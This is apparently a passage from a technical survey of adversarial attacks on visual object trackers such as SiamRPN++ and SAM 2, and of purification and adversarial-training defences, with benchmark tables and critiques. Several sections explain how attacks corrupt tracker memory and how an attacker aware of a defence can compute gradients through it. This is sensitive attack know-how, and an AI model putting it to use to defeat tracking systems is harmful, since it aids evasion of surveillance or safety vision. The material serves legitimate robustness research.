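OSTrack also makes hard decisions. As features pass through the network, it discards search tokens that it classifies as background, which saves computation. An attacker could try to push the target's tokens below the cutoff so that later layers never receive them. The argument about jumps would apply here too, because a tiny change in a token's rank can decide whether the network keeps it. Liang and colleagues' experiments cover gates on whole blocks but not the removal of single tokens, so the strength of such an attack is unknown.

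## How template updating and memory prolong an attack

A tracker can keep failing after the attacker stops altering the video. The attacker may have changed the template, the search region may have moved off the target, or the tracker may have stored wrong images of the target. Each problem needs a different remedy.

An altered template does damage until the tracker gets a new one, even if every later frame is clean.

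If the search region has moved off the target, as in the drift example, the tracker can still fail even when the template and the new frames are all clean. It recovers if the target comes back into the search region, if a long-term tracker widens its search, or if someone restarts it. Trackers recover more easily from errors in size than from errors in position. If an attack has halved the width of the box but left it centred on the target, the box returns to 90 per cent of its proper width in four clean frames, given OpenMMLab's settings, a score of 0.9 and correct size predictions from then on.

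Some trackers store crops or features from later frames so that they can follow a target that turns or changes shape. If an attack causes a tracker to store the wrong images, the damage lasts until the tracker discards them or gives enough weight to a clean first template. But the tracker can keep storing wrong images after the noise stops. If its box is on the background, it will store background crops that are free of noise, so clearing its memory does not help unless someone also moves the box back to the target.

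### Averages and learned updates

The oldest update rule is a running average. If $T_i$ is the template cropped from frame $i$ and $\tilde T_i$ the accumulated template, then

$$\tilde T_i = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde T_{i-1} + \gamma\,T_i$$

with γ often set to about 0.01. This rule accepts every crop, good or bad. After 30 frames of wrong crops, they make up 26 per cent of the template. If the box then returns to the target, that share halves every 69 frames, or about every 2.3 seconds of ordinary video. The first template fades at the same rate and makes up less than 5 per cent of the average after 300 frames. Zhang, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Model Update for Siamese Trackers*, give this as one reason why such a tracker cannot recover from drift: it loses the only template that certainly shows the target.

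Zhang and colleagues' replacement, UpdateNet, is a small convolutional network that combines the first template, the accumulated template and the current crop. It predicts a correction and adds it to the first template, so the original appearance stays in the template. They trained the network to match the true template in the next frame. They took the current crops from boxes that a real tracker had predicted, so the network learned from crops with ordinary position errors. They did not train it on adversarial noise. The method has no step that rejects bad crops, so a corrupted crop always enters the calculation, and its influence depends on what the network learned.

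*Learning Dynamic Siamese Network for Visual Object Tracking* (Guo, Feng and colleagues, 2017) presents DSiam, a tracker that keeps the first template and learns a transformation to make it resemble the latest crop. A second transformation suppresses the background in the search region. DSiam relearns both transformations after each frame and does not store the old ones, which, according to the paper, removes the risk of accumulating errors. It skips the update if the highest matching response is zero or lower.

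The first template protects DSiam less than this description suggests. Let $\hat F_1$ and $\hat F_{t-1}$ be the Fourier transforms of the features of the first template and the latest crop, and λ the weight that keeps the transformation small. Applying the published solution to the first template gives

$$\frac{|\hat F_1|^2}{|\hat F_1|^2+\lambda}\;\hat F_{t-1}$$

At frequencies where the first template's content is strong compared with λ, the result is almost the same as the latest crop, so the first template acts mainly as a filter on that crop. *Learning Dynamic Siamese Network for Visual Object Tracking* found that replacing the template with the latest crop tracked less accurately, so the filtering does help. But if the latest box was on the background, the tracker will look for that background in the next frame. The zero threshold blocks the update only when nothing matches well, so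 it doesn't block updates when an attack creates a convincing false target. If the box is still on the target when the noise stops, a single clean frame is enough to replace the corrupted transformation.

### Updates in transformer trackers

*MixFormer* (2022) describes a tracker that keeps one static template and one or more online templates. Before the tracker stores a new crop, a score prediction module rates its reliability and treats a score below 0.5 as negative. The tracker replaces an online template only at set intervals, using the highest-scoring candidate.

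This rule should reject many frames from an attack that only lowers the tracker's confidence. An attack that produces a confident wrong box could still pass, and it needs only one frame per interval to do so. If the attack covers the whole interval, every candidate comes from an altered frame, and the best of them can still pass. The bad online template then stays in use until a later interval ends, even if the frames in between are clean. The static template limits the damage but cannot remove the bad online template.

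ROMTrack has no such check. It passes information between frames through variation tokens, which Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues define as

$$vt_{k,t} = ht_{k,t-1}$$

where $ht_{k,t-1}$ holds the features of the hybrid template in layer $k$ at the previous frame. The hybrid template is the copy that mixes with the search region, so noise in one search region can reach the next frame. *Robust Object Modeling for Visual Tracking* (2023), which introduced ROMTrack, feeds the original template in again at every frame and replaces the tokens each time. However, the new hybrid template also attends to the old tokens, so traces of a corrupted frame could last longer than one frame. ROMTrack's other copy of the template stays clean unless the attacker alters the first frame.

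SAM 2 keeps more information from past frames. *SAM 2* (2024) describes a memory bank that stores features of earlier frames together with their predicted masks. The bank also holds object pointers, which are short vectors that summarise the object. In the version used by *3AM* (2026), the bank contains the first frame, up to six recent frames and up to 16 pointers. The first frame always stays, while each new frame replaces the oldest of the six recent ones (*A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2*, 2024).

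A corrupted recent frame therefore leaves SAM 2's memory bank after six more frames, or a fifth of a second at 30 frames per second. By then it has influenced six new predictions, which have also entered the bank, so one wrong mask can lead to others long after the original frame has left. SAM 2 estimates whether the object is present, but the standard rule does not use this estimate to keep frames out of recent memory.

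### Does updating make attacks worse?

Chen and colleagues, who designed the dual-attention attack, predicted that trackers that update as they run, such as CREST, MDNet and ATOM, would almost stop working after an attack, but they did not test these trackers.

In the SPARK experiments, Guo and colleagues tested the idea by adding DSiam's updates to their three SiamRPN trackers. They applied the noise computed for the original trackers to the updating versions. The table shows how far the untargeted attack reduced precision on OTB100, in percentage points.

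| Feature network | Fixed template | With DSiam's updates |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 54.1 | 56.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.8 | 37.1 |

Guo and colleagues write that trackers lose more precision under attack when they update, because they learn from results that the attack has already falsified. This is true of MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50 but not of AlexNet, which had little left to lose because the attack had already reduced its precision to 6.4 per cent. The clearest support comes from ResNet-50, where updating added 7.3 points to the loss. For MobileNetV2, half of the extra loss comes from a better starting point. Updating raised its clean precision from 86.4 to 87.8 per cent and lowered its precision under attack from 32.3 to 31.0 per cent.

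However, steering became harder, with the targeted success rate falling from 74.6 to 65.9 per cent with AlexNet and from 51.4 to 44.4 per cent with MobileNetV2. Noise computed for a fixed template may put the false peak in the wrong place once the template has changed. An attacker who computed the noise on the updating tracker could correct for this, so these results may understate how vulnerable updating trackers are.

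The cooling-shrinking attack (CSA) gives a similar but smaller difference. Yan and colleagues applied its noise to the search regions of DaSiamRPN on LaSOT, with and without UpdateNet. Success fell from 0.458 to 0.400 without UpdateNet and from 0.465 to 0.399 with it. The version with UpdateNet lost more (0.066 against 0.058) because it started higher. Under attack the two versions scored almost the same, so the noise cancelled the benefit of UpdateNet but did not make the tracker noticeably worse than the version without it. The version without UpdateNet may also update its template, because Zhang and colleagues list DaSiamRPN both among trackers that use a running average and among those that never update.

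Updating also does little harm if the noise does not fool the tracker in the first place. Guo and colleagues applied noise from the AlexNet tracker to five correlation-filter trackers, which typically update their filters throughout the video. Precision fell by only 0.2 to 3.3 points.

Other comparisons do not support the prediction that updating trackers would collapse. In separate experiments on OTB100, PrDiMP, which retrains its classifier during the video, had slightly higher success under the dual-attention attack than SiamRPN++. These trackers differ in many other ways, so the DSiam and UpdateNet comparisons, where the difference is 0 to 7 points, remain the most useful evidence. In both comparisons, the attacker altered every frame, so the results measure how much damage an ongoing attack does, not how long the damage lasts after the attack stops.

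### How DistractAttack finds something else to track

*Distractors are the Real Enemy* describes DistractAttack, which exploits SAM 2's reliance on its own past predictions. The attack runs in parallel on the clean and the altered video and fills two stores of features.

During the clean run, the attacker stores up to 20 appearances of the target. A frame is added only if SAM 2 predicts a mask overlap above 0.5 and gives a positive score for the object's presence, and if the target looks different enough from the entries already stored. This store is more selective than SAM 2's own recent memory, which takes every frame.

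The altered run helps to fill a store of up to ten distractors. For each candidate region the attacker averages the features into a vector $q$ and compares it with the closest stored entry $e$. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, the attacker merges them:

$$e \leftarrow 0.9\,e + 0.1\,q$$

Otherwise $q$ takes an empty slot or replaces the entry with the fewest updates, so distractors that keep reappearing stay in the store while chance resemblances drop out.

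The attacker then lowers three losses together: one that erases the target's mask, one that encourages a mask on the distractors, and the feature loss. The attacker erases the mask only where the clean run found the target, so that a mask can appear elsewhere. Distractors that resemble entries in the store count for more. If $a_j$ is the similarity of distractor $j$ to its closest match in the store, its weight is

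$$w_j = \frac{e^{a_j/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{a_k/0.1}}$$

If two distractors have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, the more similar one gets 88 per cent of the weight. Concentrating the weight helps the attack because SAM 2 follows a single object, and pushing the mask towards several places at once is less effective.

In tests of the store, out-of-date distractors could make the attack weaker than using no distractors. When the stores contained only the first frame's features, one perturbation per video lowered tracking quality, measured as average overlap, only to 0.742, which was less damage than erasing the mask alone caused.

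### Two ways for SAM 2 to fail

*Distractors are the Real Enemy* divides failures into two kinds. The drift-rate error is the share of frames in which the target is visible but SAM 2's mask does not touch it. The not-reported error is the share in which the target is visible but SAM 2 produces no mask. In the remaining frames, the predicted box overlaps the target at least slightly, but the result can still be very poor.

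The table gives results for 104 videos, each cut to 100 frames. Attacks on all frames had a budget of 8, and attacks on the first frame had a budget of 4.

| Attack | Altered frames | Tracking quality | Some overlap (%) | Drift-rate error (%) | Not-reported error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.836 | 98.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| UAP-SAM2 | all | 0.689 | 95.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| DistractAttack | all | 0.420 | 73.4 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
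| UAP-SAM2 | first | 0.245 | 48.1 | 1.4 | 50.5 |
| VOSPGD | first | 0.172 | 28.1 | 2.6 | 69.5 |
| DistractAttack | first | 0.076 | 25.0 | 9.3 | 65.7 |

UAP-SAM2 disturbs each frame's features and their consistency with those of the neighbouring frame. VOSPGD, originally an attack on video segmentation, stores the altered first frame in memory and then gives the tracker the clean version of the same frame. The attacker optimises the noise so that the tracker fails on the clean frame when it uses this memory, which is a simple simulation of what happens later in the video.

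Altering only the first frame does far more damage than altering every frame, even with half the budget. The different budgets do not explain the result, because with a budget of 4 in both cases, DistractAttack left a quality of 0.562 when it altered every frame and 0.076 when it altered only the first. CSA showed the opposite pattern on SiamRPN++, where noise in the search regions did more harm than noise in the template.

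One reason may be that a perturbation for the whole video has to work on 100 different images, while a first-frame perturbation has to work on only one. Longer optimisation supports this explanation, since going from 10 to 15 passes lowered the quality under the video-wide attack from 0.420 to 0.343 but hardly changed the first-frame result. Another possible reason is that the same noise in the stored and current frames shifts their features in similar ways, so they still match. Applying the first-frame noise to every frame would test this, but the paper does not do so.

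The two versions also make SAM 2 fail in different ways. After a first-frame attack, SAM 2 mostly reports that the target is absent, and each empty prediction then enters its recent memory. The video-wide attack causes a more even mix of empty predictions and drift. In the first-frame setting, DistractAttack's advantage over VOSPGD comes partly from the kind of failure it causes. Both attacks leave some overlap with the target in about a quarter of frames, but DistractAttack causes over three times as much drift and slightly fewer empty masks.

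The results for older attacks are less certain, because the researchers adapted these attacks to SAM 2 themselves. For UAD, an attack on image segmentation, they report a tracking quality (average overlap) of 0.764 after first-frame noise, but some overlap in only 66.8 per cent of frames. The average can exceed the share of frames with any overlap only if the target is out of view for much of the video.

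The first-frame attack uses 20 frames by default to collect distractors, but a version that used only the first frame still lowered the quality to 0.131. The attack also does not need obvious lookalikes in the scene. It was about as strong on two sets of videos full of distractors as on GOT-10k and an extension of LaSOT, which the researchers did not select for distractors. The kind of failure did depend on the scene. Under the video-wide attack, the drift-rate error was 18.4 per cent on the underwater videos of UTB180 and 4.5 per cent on GOT-10k.

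### Memories designed to resist distractors

Several extensions of SAM 2 change which frames it stores or how it uses them. DAM4SAM adds a distractor-aware memory, SAMURAI uses motion to select memories, and SAM2Long follows several possible tracks at once. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* tested these and two others, SAMITE and HiM2SAM. Under the video-wide attack, DAM4SAM and SAM2Long were slightly more resistant than the rest, and SAMURAI's performance fell the most. DAM4SAM was also the most resistant to the first-frame attack, but its performance still fell sharply.

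Noise computed on one tracker also worked on others in tests with SAM 2 and four of its extensions. First-frame noise left the other trackers with a quality of 0.076 to 0.192, and video-wide noise left them with 0.447 to 0.642. All five trackers use the same trained network, SAM2.1-L, so although the paper calls this a black-box attack, the attacker has the victim's parameters and lacks only its memory rule. The results are good evidence that changing the memory rule offers little protection, but they give little reason to expect the noise to work on an unrelated tracker.

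If the tracker always keeps the first frame and the attacker has altered it, a rule for choosing among later frames cannot remove the altered frame.

The researchers also weighted each memory between 0.75 and 1.25 according to SAM 2's confidence in it, an idea taken from SAM2Long, and recomputed the attack against this version. Quality rose from 0.420 to 0.476 under the video-wide attack and from 0.076 to 0.101 under the first-frame attack, but drift under the first-frame attack also rose slightly, from 9.3 to 10.6 per cent. The small gain in quality is unsurprising, because an attack can make a wrong mask look reliable, and even the lowest weight only weakens a memory.

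### Recovery after the noise stops

The most direct way to measure persistence would be to attack part of a video, stop, and count how many clean frames pass before the tracker finds its target again. None of the attacks described so far was published with such an experiment.

The first-frame attack on SAM 2 comes closest to showing that memory prolongs an attack. All 99 later frames are clean, yet the tracker overlaps its target in only a quarter of them. SAM 2 encodes the whole frame, so the failure must come from its stored memory rather than a misplaced search region. Its memory of recent frames is completely replaced about 16 times in that period, so either the altered first frame keeps causing new errors or errors stored in recent memory cause further ones. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because the altered frame never leaves the memory. It also covers only about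 three seconds of video at an ordinary frame rate, which is too short to show whether SAM 2 would recover later.

*Distractors are the Real Enemy* also tests longer videos, but keeps the noise on throughout. The researchers computed perturbations on the first 100 frames of ten videos and applied them unchanged to up to 1,000 frames. Tracking quality rose by 28.7 per cent under DistractAttack and by 46.1 per cent under UAP-SAM2, so both attacks weakened as the video moved away from the frames used to compute the noise. The starting scores must have been lower than in the main results, because a 46.1 per cent rise from 0.689 would exceed the maximum of 1.

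VOT2018 does not measure recovery either, because its restarts remove all three sources of lasting damage at once.

A better experiment would stop the noise at a fixed frame and then continue tracking in three separate runs. The first would leave the tracker as it is, the second would put the box back on the target but keep the images stored in memory, and the third would also replace those images with ones from a clean run. The difference between the first two runs would show how much damage comes from the misplaced box, and the difference between the last two would show how much comes from the memory. Repeating the test after 1, 10 and 100 attacked frames would show how quickly each kind of damage builds up.

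## Defences: purifying the input and training on attacked frames

A defender can clean the image before the tracker processes it or make the tracker less sensitive to noise. In the first approach, called purification, a separate program cleans each crop before the tracker receives it. The tracker stays the same, so one purifier can in principle protect several trackers, but purification takes time on every frame and may remove detail that the tracker needs.

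The second approach, adversarial training, retrains the tracker on attacked images labelled with the correct boxes:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the tracker with parameters θ and $y$ is the correct answer. The inner step searches for the most harmful noise within the budget, and the outer step changes the tracker so that this noise does less harm. Adversarial training adds no time during tracking, but retraining is slow and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on clean video. Neither approach moves a misplaced box back to the target, and trackers that store later frames still need rules about what to store.

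How well a defence works depends on whether the attacker knows about it. If $D$ is the purifier, an attacker who doesn't know about it looks for noise that raises $L(f(x+\delta))$. An attacker who does know raises $L(f(D(x+\delta)))$ instead. Most purifiers are neural networks, so the attacker can compute the gradient through them with the chain rule:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(D(x))\big) = J_D(x)^{T}\,\nabla_u L\big(f(u)\big)\Big|_{u=D(x)}$$

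where $J_D$ holds the derivatives of the purifier's output with respect to its input. A purifier trained on known attacks learns to remove the patterns that those attacks produce. Other patterns may pass through it, or make the purifier itself produce a misleading image, and this gradient helps the attacker find them. If part of the purifier has no useful gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG compression, the attacker can use a smooth approximation for that part. If the purifier is random, the attacker can average the gradient over several runs.

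### Fine-tuning trackers on attacked images

*LRR* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared adversarial training with purification on SiamRPN++. For adversarial training, they fine-tuned the tracker on clean images mixed with images altered by FGSM, PGD or the cooling-shrinking attack (CSA). For purification, they used DISCO, adapted from image classification, and their own method, LRR. The table shows the ResNet-50 version's precision on OTB100, in per cent.

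| Defence | No attack | RTAA | IoU attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 |
| Training with FGSM | 85.1 | 53.5 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 69.6 |
| Training with PGD | 81.8 | 50.2 | 76.8 | 62.3 | 61.0 |
| Training with CSA | 84.3 | 52.2 | 77.2 | 80.9 | 65.1 |
| DISCO | 86.0 | 86.3 | 78.6 | 83.6 | 85.7 |
| LRR | 87.8 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 89.3 |

Fine-tuning lowered precision on clean video by 6 to 10 points. It helped most against the attack used in training, and against SPARK it had no effect or made tracking worse. With MobileNetV2, training on CSA raised precision under CSA from 40.9 to 76.6 per cent but lowered it under the IoU attack from 67.8 to 60.2.

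The purifiers did much better, but the comparison probably favours them. RTAA and SPARK use the gradients of the tracker they attack, so against a fine-tuned tracker they presumably used its new parameters. The attacker would then know the defence, whereas the noise used against the purifiers was generated without accounting for them. CSA's noise came from a ready-made generator in every case, and against that attack the tracker trained on CSA came within 3 points of DISCO.

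*LightPure* (2024) reports that purifiers for image classifiers usually do worse than adversarial training when the attacker fully knows the defence. The ranking in the table could therefore change if the attacker computed gradients through DISCO and LRR.

Jia and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the success score of SiamRPN++ on OTB100 from 0.038 to 0.268 under a stronger version of RTAA, still far below its score of 0.695 without an attack. Blurring the images instead raised the score to 0.340.

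### Subtracting an estimated perturbation

The RTAA defence, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2020 together with the attack, uses the same loss in the opposite direction. The attack raises $L_{\text{adv}}$ to push the tracker's output towards false labels, and the defence lowers it. For each frame, the defender does the following:

1. Subtract a scaled version of the correction found for the previous frame.
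2. Create correct and false labels from the tracker's previous box, as in the attack.
3. Compute the gradient $r$ of $L_{\text{adv}}$ with respect to the image and update the image with

$$I_{m+1} = I_m - \text{Trunc}(\beta r)$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then run the tracker on the result.

Here β sets the step size, and Trunc limits the change to each pixel value. The defence computes a new perturbation that makes the tracker's output agree better with the previous box. Jia and colleagues describe this as estimating and removing the attacker's noise, but the defence has no direct information about that noise. It can change a pixel value by at most 5, while the attack can change it by 10, so at least half of the noise remains wherever the attacker used the full 10.

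The table shows Jia and colleagues' 2024 results for five trackers. Each sequence gives the score without an attack, under RTAA, and under RTAA with the defence.

| Tracker | OTB100 success | VOT2018 EAO | VOT2018 EAO with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.695 → 0.038 → 0.413 | 0.415 → 0.082 → 0.209 | 0.284 |
| SiamCAR | 0.697 → 0.126 → 0.353 | 0.354 → 0.104 → 0.136 | 0.304 |
| RT-MDNet | 0.643 → 0.131 → 0.420 | 0.176 → 0.076 → 0.110 | 0.137 |
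| DiMP | 0.686 → 0.064 → 0.397 | 0.412 → 0.089 → 0.203 | 0.373 |
| TransT | 0.689 → 0.164 → 0.384 | 0.287 → 0.090 → 0.121 | 0.243 |

On OTB100, the defence restores the trackers to between 51 and 65 per cent of their original success. On VOT2018, every defended tracker still scores lower under attack than the same tracker does undefended under random noise of the same strength. Much of the harm specific to adversarial noise therefore remains.

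The defence seems to have restored only part of DaSiamRPN's performance on OTB100. Jia and colleagues (2020) report a success score of 0.721 with the defence, which would be higher than the tracker's 0.655 without an attack. The 0.721 is probably a precision score, because the same passage gives 0.880 for the tracker on clean video. On VOT2018, the defence raised DaSiamRPN's EAO from 0.097 to 0.195, about half of its original 0.380.

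The previous box is a reasonable guide while the tracker is on its target. Once the tracker has drifted, the defence labels a patch of background as the target. Lowering the loss then raises the scores of candidates on that patch and lowers those elsewhere, including any on the real target. If an attacker pushes the box off the target for a few frames, the defence could therefore help keep it off. VOT2018 partly hides this problem because it puts the box back on the target after each failure.

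Jia and colleagues report that the defence slightly improves tracking on most clean videos, and suggest that it removes natural noise from the camera. It may also help by favouring the previous position, which is usually a good guess when the target moves slowly.

When Chen and colleagues retested the defence on SiamRPN++ using the official code, however, precision on clean OTB100 videos fell from 91.4 to 72.0 per cent. The defence raised precision under RTAA from 32.7 to 76.5 per cent, but lowered it under the IoU attack from 75.9 to 56.1, under CSA from 47.2 to 31.6 and under SPARK from 69.8 to 60.6. Jia and colleagues, by contrast, found improvements under the last three attacks.

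The settings may explain the conflict. Jia and colleagues choose the step size and the limit on each step by hand for different attacks and trackers. In the retest, the defended tracker did better on videos attacked with RTAA than on clean ones, as one would expect if the settings suited RTAA and overcorrected everything else. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect, or whether there is one, cannot tune the settings this way.

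The defence is also slow. Chen and colleagues measured 215 milliseconds per frame, which limits the tracker to fewer than 5 frames a second. Both studies used attacks designed without the defence in mind, so their results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who took it into account.

### Rebuilding the search region

LRR stands for language-driven resamplable continuous representation. It treats a short piece of video as a function that gives a colour for any position and time, including positions between pixels. To rebuild a pixel, it combines information from the pixels around it:

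$$\hat V(p) = \sum_{q\in N_p} \omega_q\, f_\theta\big(z_q,\,\text{dist}(p,q)\big)$$

Here $z_q$ is a feature vector for the neighbouring pixel $q$, $f_\theta$ is a small network that predicts a colour from it, and the weights $\omega_q$ depend on the distance. LRR first combines neighbours within the image and then combines the results from five successive frames, which takes less computation than doing both at once.

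A second network predicts a small offset $\Delta p$ to the sampling position from the pixel's features and the object's category. LRR chooses this category using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find the closest match to the template in a list of categories. The rebuilt pixel at position $\bar p$ then takes the colour $\hat V(\bar p+\Delta p)$. This is meant to keep the rebuilt image consistent with the kind of object being tracked.

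Chen and colleagues trained LRR on about 490,000 samples, each pairing a short sequence with a template. They added FGSM noise computed on the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++ and trained the networks to reproduce the clean frame. LRR's training therefore included none of the four attacks in the comparison. However, SPARK and RTAA also build on gradient-sign steps, and the first tracker in the comparison was the one used to compute the training noise.

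On clean OTB100 video, LRR lowered the ResNet-50 version's precision by 3.6 points and had almost no effect on the MobileNetV2 version's. On VOT2019, however, it lowered the MobileNetV2 version's EAO from 0.267 to 0.240 on clean video and raised it only from 0.125 to 0.166 under the IoU attack. On TrackingNet, it raised the ResNet-50 version's precision under SPARK from 29.6 to 55.1 per cent, compared with 69.4 per cent for the undefended tracker on clean video.

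The text description contributes little. The table shows OTB100 precision, in per cent, for simpler versions of the method.

| Version | No attack | RTAA | IoU attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding from one frame | 86.5 | 84.9 | 78.7 | 82.6 | 85.5 |
| Rebuilding from five frames | 88.1 | 85.9 | 84.0 | 85.9 | 87.7 |
| With offsets but no text | 88.1 | 86.1 | 84.4 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
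| Full LRR | 87.8 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 89.3 |

Rebuilding the image from a single frame gives most of the benefit. Using five frames helps most against the IoU attack, and the text helps most against CSA, where it adds 3.4 points.

Even ordinary resizing removes much of the damage. When Chen and colleagues shrank the images to 30 per cent of their width and height and then enlarged them again, precision under RTAA rose from 32.7 to 80.2 per cent. A milder reduction to 70 per cent brought precision under SPARK to 88.1 per cent, close to the 89.3 per cent reached with LRR. JPEG compression at 90 per cent quality also raised precision under RTAA, to 66.1 per cent.

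These results suggest that the noise in the tests is fairly easy to remove. An attacker who knew about the resizing could include it in the optimisation and look for coarser patterns that survive it. Hou and colleagues' low-frequency attack already uses smooth patterns, though they did not design it to survive resizing.

The version of RTAA in these tests was also much weaker than the original. It reduced SiamRPN++'s precision on OTB100 to 32.7 per cent, while Jia and colleagues' own version reduced it to 3.3 per cent. LRR's recovery to 86.9 per cent is therefore not directly comparable with the 53.5 per cent that Jia and colleagues' defence reached from a much lower starting point. A fair comparison would test both defences against the stronger version of the attack.

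LRR takes 39 milliseconds per frame on an RTX A6000, which Chen and colleagues report as about 25 frames a second. That figure excludes the ResNet-50 tracker, which needs another 16 milliseconds, so the two would process about 18 frames a second if run one after the other. Chen and colleagues suggest skipping the defence on frames where the box changes little, which could avoid running it on about a quarter of frames. An attacker who knew this rule could try to make the box drift too slowly to trigger the defence.

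### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models learn to turn noise into images step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses such a model to clean images before a classifier reads them. It first adds random noise to the attacked image $x'$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where ϵ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. The model then removes the noise in steps. The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's pattern, so that the model restores an ordinary image without it. Too much noise also destroys real detail. *LightPure* reports that 7.5 to 15 per cent of the full noising process is enough, depending on the dataset.

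*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* describes purification with diffusion models as too slow for real-time tasks, and tests on SiamRPN++ support this. The table shows Chen and colleagues' results on OTB100 with different numbers of steps.

| Steps | Clean precision (%) | RTAA | IoU attack | CSA | Time per frame (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9 | 52.3 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 146 |
| 10 | 88.1 | 53.7 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 742 |
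| 50 | 88.2 | 54.2 | 79.0 | 84.3 | 3,391 |

Running DiffPure for 50 steps instead of 1 takes 23 times as long and adds less than 2 points under any attack. Under RTAA, it recovers much less precision than resizing the frames to 30 per cent does, but it preserves more precision on clean video.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025) present DiffDf, a faster method made for trackers, in *Towards Effective and Efficient Adversarial Defense with Diffusion Models*. It runs at more than 30 frames a second and leaves the tracker unchanged. They trained it on 50,000 pairs of clean and attacked images from GOT-10k, with noise from CSA and the IoU attack.

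DiffDf's training combines the usual diffusion loss, which compares the predicted noise with the added Gaussian noise, with three others. One compares the result with the clean image using features from a ResNet-50, and another compares their local structure using SSIM. The third, which the paper calls a pixel reconstruction loss, has the same formula as the diffusion loss and so only gives it more weight. Because the Gaussian noise is added to the attacked image, training with this formula alone would make the network restore that image, including the attacker's noise. If the published formulas match the code, the network must learn to remove the attacker's noise through the other two losses.

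DiffDf reverses most of the damage from CSA. When CSA altered both the template and the search regions on LaSOT, DiffDf raised the success of SiamRPN++ from 0.168 to 0.466, compared with 0.496 without an attack. On VOT2018, DiffDf raised EAO from 0.073 to 0.305, compared with 0.374 without an attack.

These results are for an attack that was also in the training data. The scores without the defence nearly match Yan and colleagues' published CSA scores, which suggests that Xu and colleagues used the original generator. That generator was designed using the tracker but not the purifier, so the scores do not measure how well DiffDf would handle noise designed to get past it.

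Work on classifiers shows that attacking through a diffusion purifier is possible but difficult. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* tested DiffPure against attackers who computed gradients through the whole process, and DiffPure did much better than earlier defences. Later, *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, which succeeded against these defences. It explains that general methods had failed because gradients vanished or exploded over many steps, the calculation needed too much memory, and the purifier was random. A defence can therefore survive one informed attack and still fail against a better one. DiffDf might be easier to attack if it uses fewer steps, since the gradient would have a shorter path, but this needs testing.

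### AADN and an attacker who retrains

Wu and colleagues' auxiliary adversarial defence network, AADN, is one of the few tracking defences with published results against attackers who know it. It consists of two U-Nets placed in front of the tracker, one for the template and one for the search region. The defender can use either or both. The tracker's parameters stay fixed during training, which proceeds as follows for each batch:

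1. Add random noise of up to 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale to the images.
2. Run AADN and the tracker, and compute the loss.
3. Take one gradient-sign step of 2.5 that raises the loss, and add it to the noise.
4. Run both networks again on the altered images and update AADN to lower the loss.

The loss, called Dua-Loss, is the sum of the tracker's ordinary classification and box-correction losses, so the noise attacks both outputs. Using both losses helps only slightly. When CSA attacked the search regions on OTB100, success was 0.561 with both, 0.554 with classification alone and 0.539 with box correction alone.

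AADN combines the two approaches by adversarially training a purifier instead of the tracker. The gradient in step 3 passes through AADN, so training includes an attacker who knows the defence. But that attacker takes only one step, and its budget is much smaller than the 8 to 16 used in many attacks.

To test AADN against a stronger attacker that knows about the defence, Wu and colleagues attached it to SiamRPN++ and retrained CSA's generator on the combined network. The table shows success scores on OTB100, with DiffDf's results against ordinary CSA for comparison.

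| Altered images | CSA, no defence | CSA, AADN | Retrained CSA, AADN | CSA, DiffDf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.527 | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.665 |
| Search regions | 0.349 | 0.561 | 0.461 | 0.658 |
| Both | 0.324 | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.656 |

Retraining the attack's generator removes two thirds of AADN's benefit when the attacker alters both inputs, and about half when the attacker alters only the search regions. The result is similar for DFA, another generator-based attack. With both inputs altered, AADN raises success from 0.355 to 0.555 against the ordinary DFA attack but only to 0.424 against the retrained one.

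DiffDf does better than AADN against ordinary CSA, but only DiffDf's training data included CSA. Against a retrained generator, DiffDf could lose a similar or larger share of its benefit. AADN's figures are also only an upper limit on its robustness. RTAA does far more damage than CSA on an unprotected SiamRPN++, so an attacker who ran per-frame gradient steps through AADN might reduce tracking success further.

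The VOT2018 results for AADN seem to contain an error. Wu and colleagues report that AADN made failures more frequent when retrained CSA attacked the search regions, raising the robustness score from 1.147 to 1.573. But Yan and colleagues published 1.147 as the score for CSA on the template and 2.074 as the score for the search regions. The accuracy and robustness values appear to have been swapped between the two rows. Compared with 2.074, AADN's score of 1.573 is still a reduction in failures.

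AADN's results against the IoU attack are harder to accept. The attack does less damage when it can query the defended tracker than when it cannot, although an informed attacker could do at least as well by reusing the noise from the uninformed attack. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how the attack carries noise from one frame to the next. On VOT2018, the defended tracker also has a higher EAO under the informed attack (0.334) than on clean video (0.245). These results are weak evidence of how well AADN would resist a good query attack.

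AADN is fast, adding 5.4 milliseconds per frame when it cleans both inputs to SiamRPN++, which lowers the tracker's speed from 107 to 68 frames a second. The bigger drawback is a loss of accuracy on video that has not been attacked. With both inputs cleaned, success falls from 0.695 to 0.644 on OTB100 and from 0.496 to 0.455 on LaSOT, and EAO on VOT2018 falls by 30 per cent, from 0.352 to 0.248.

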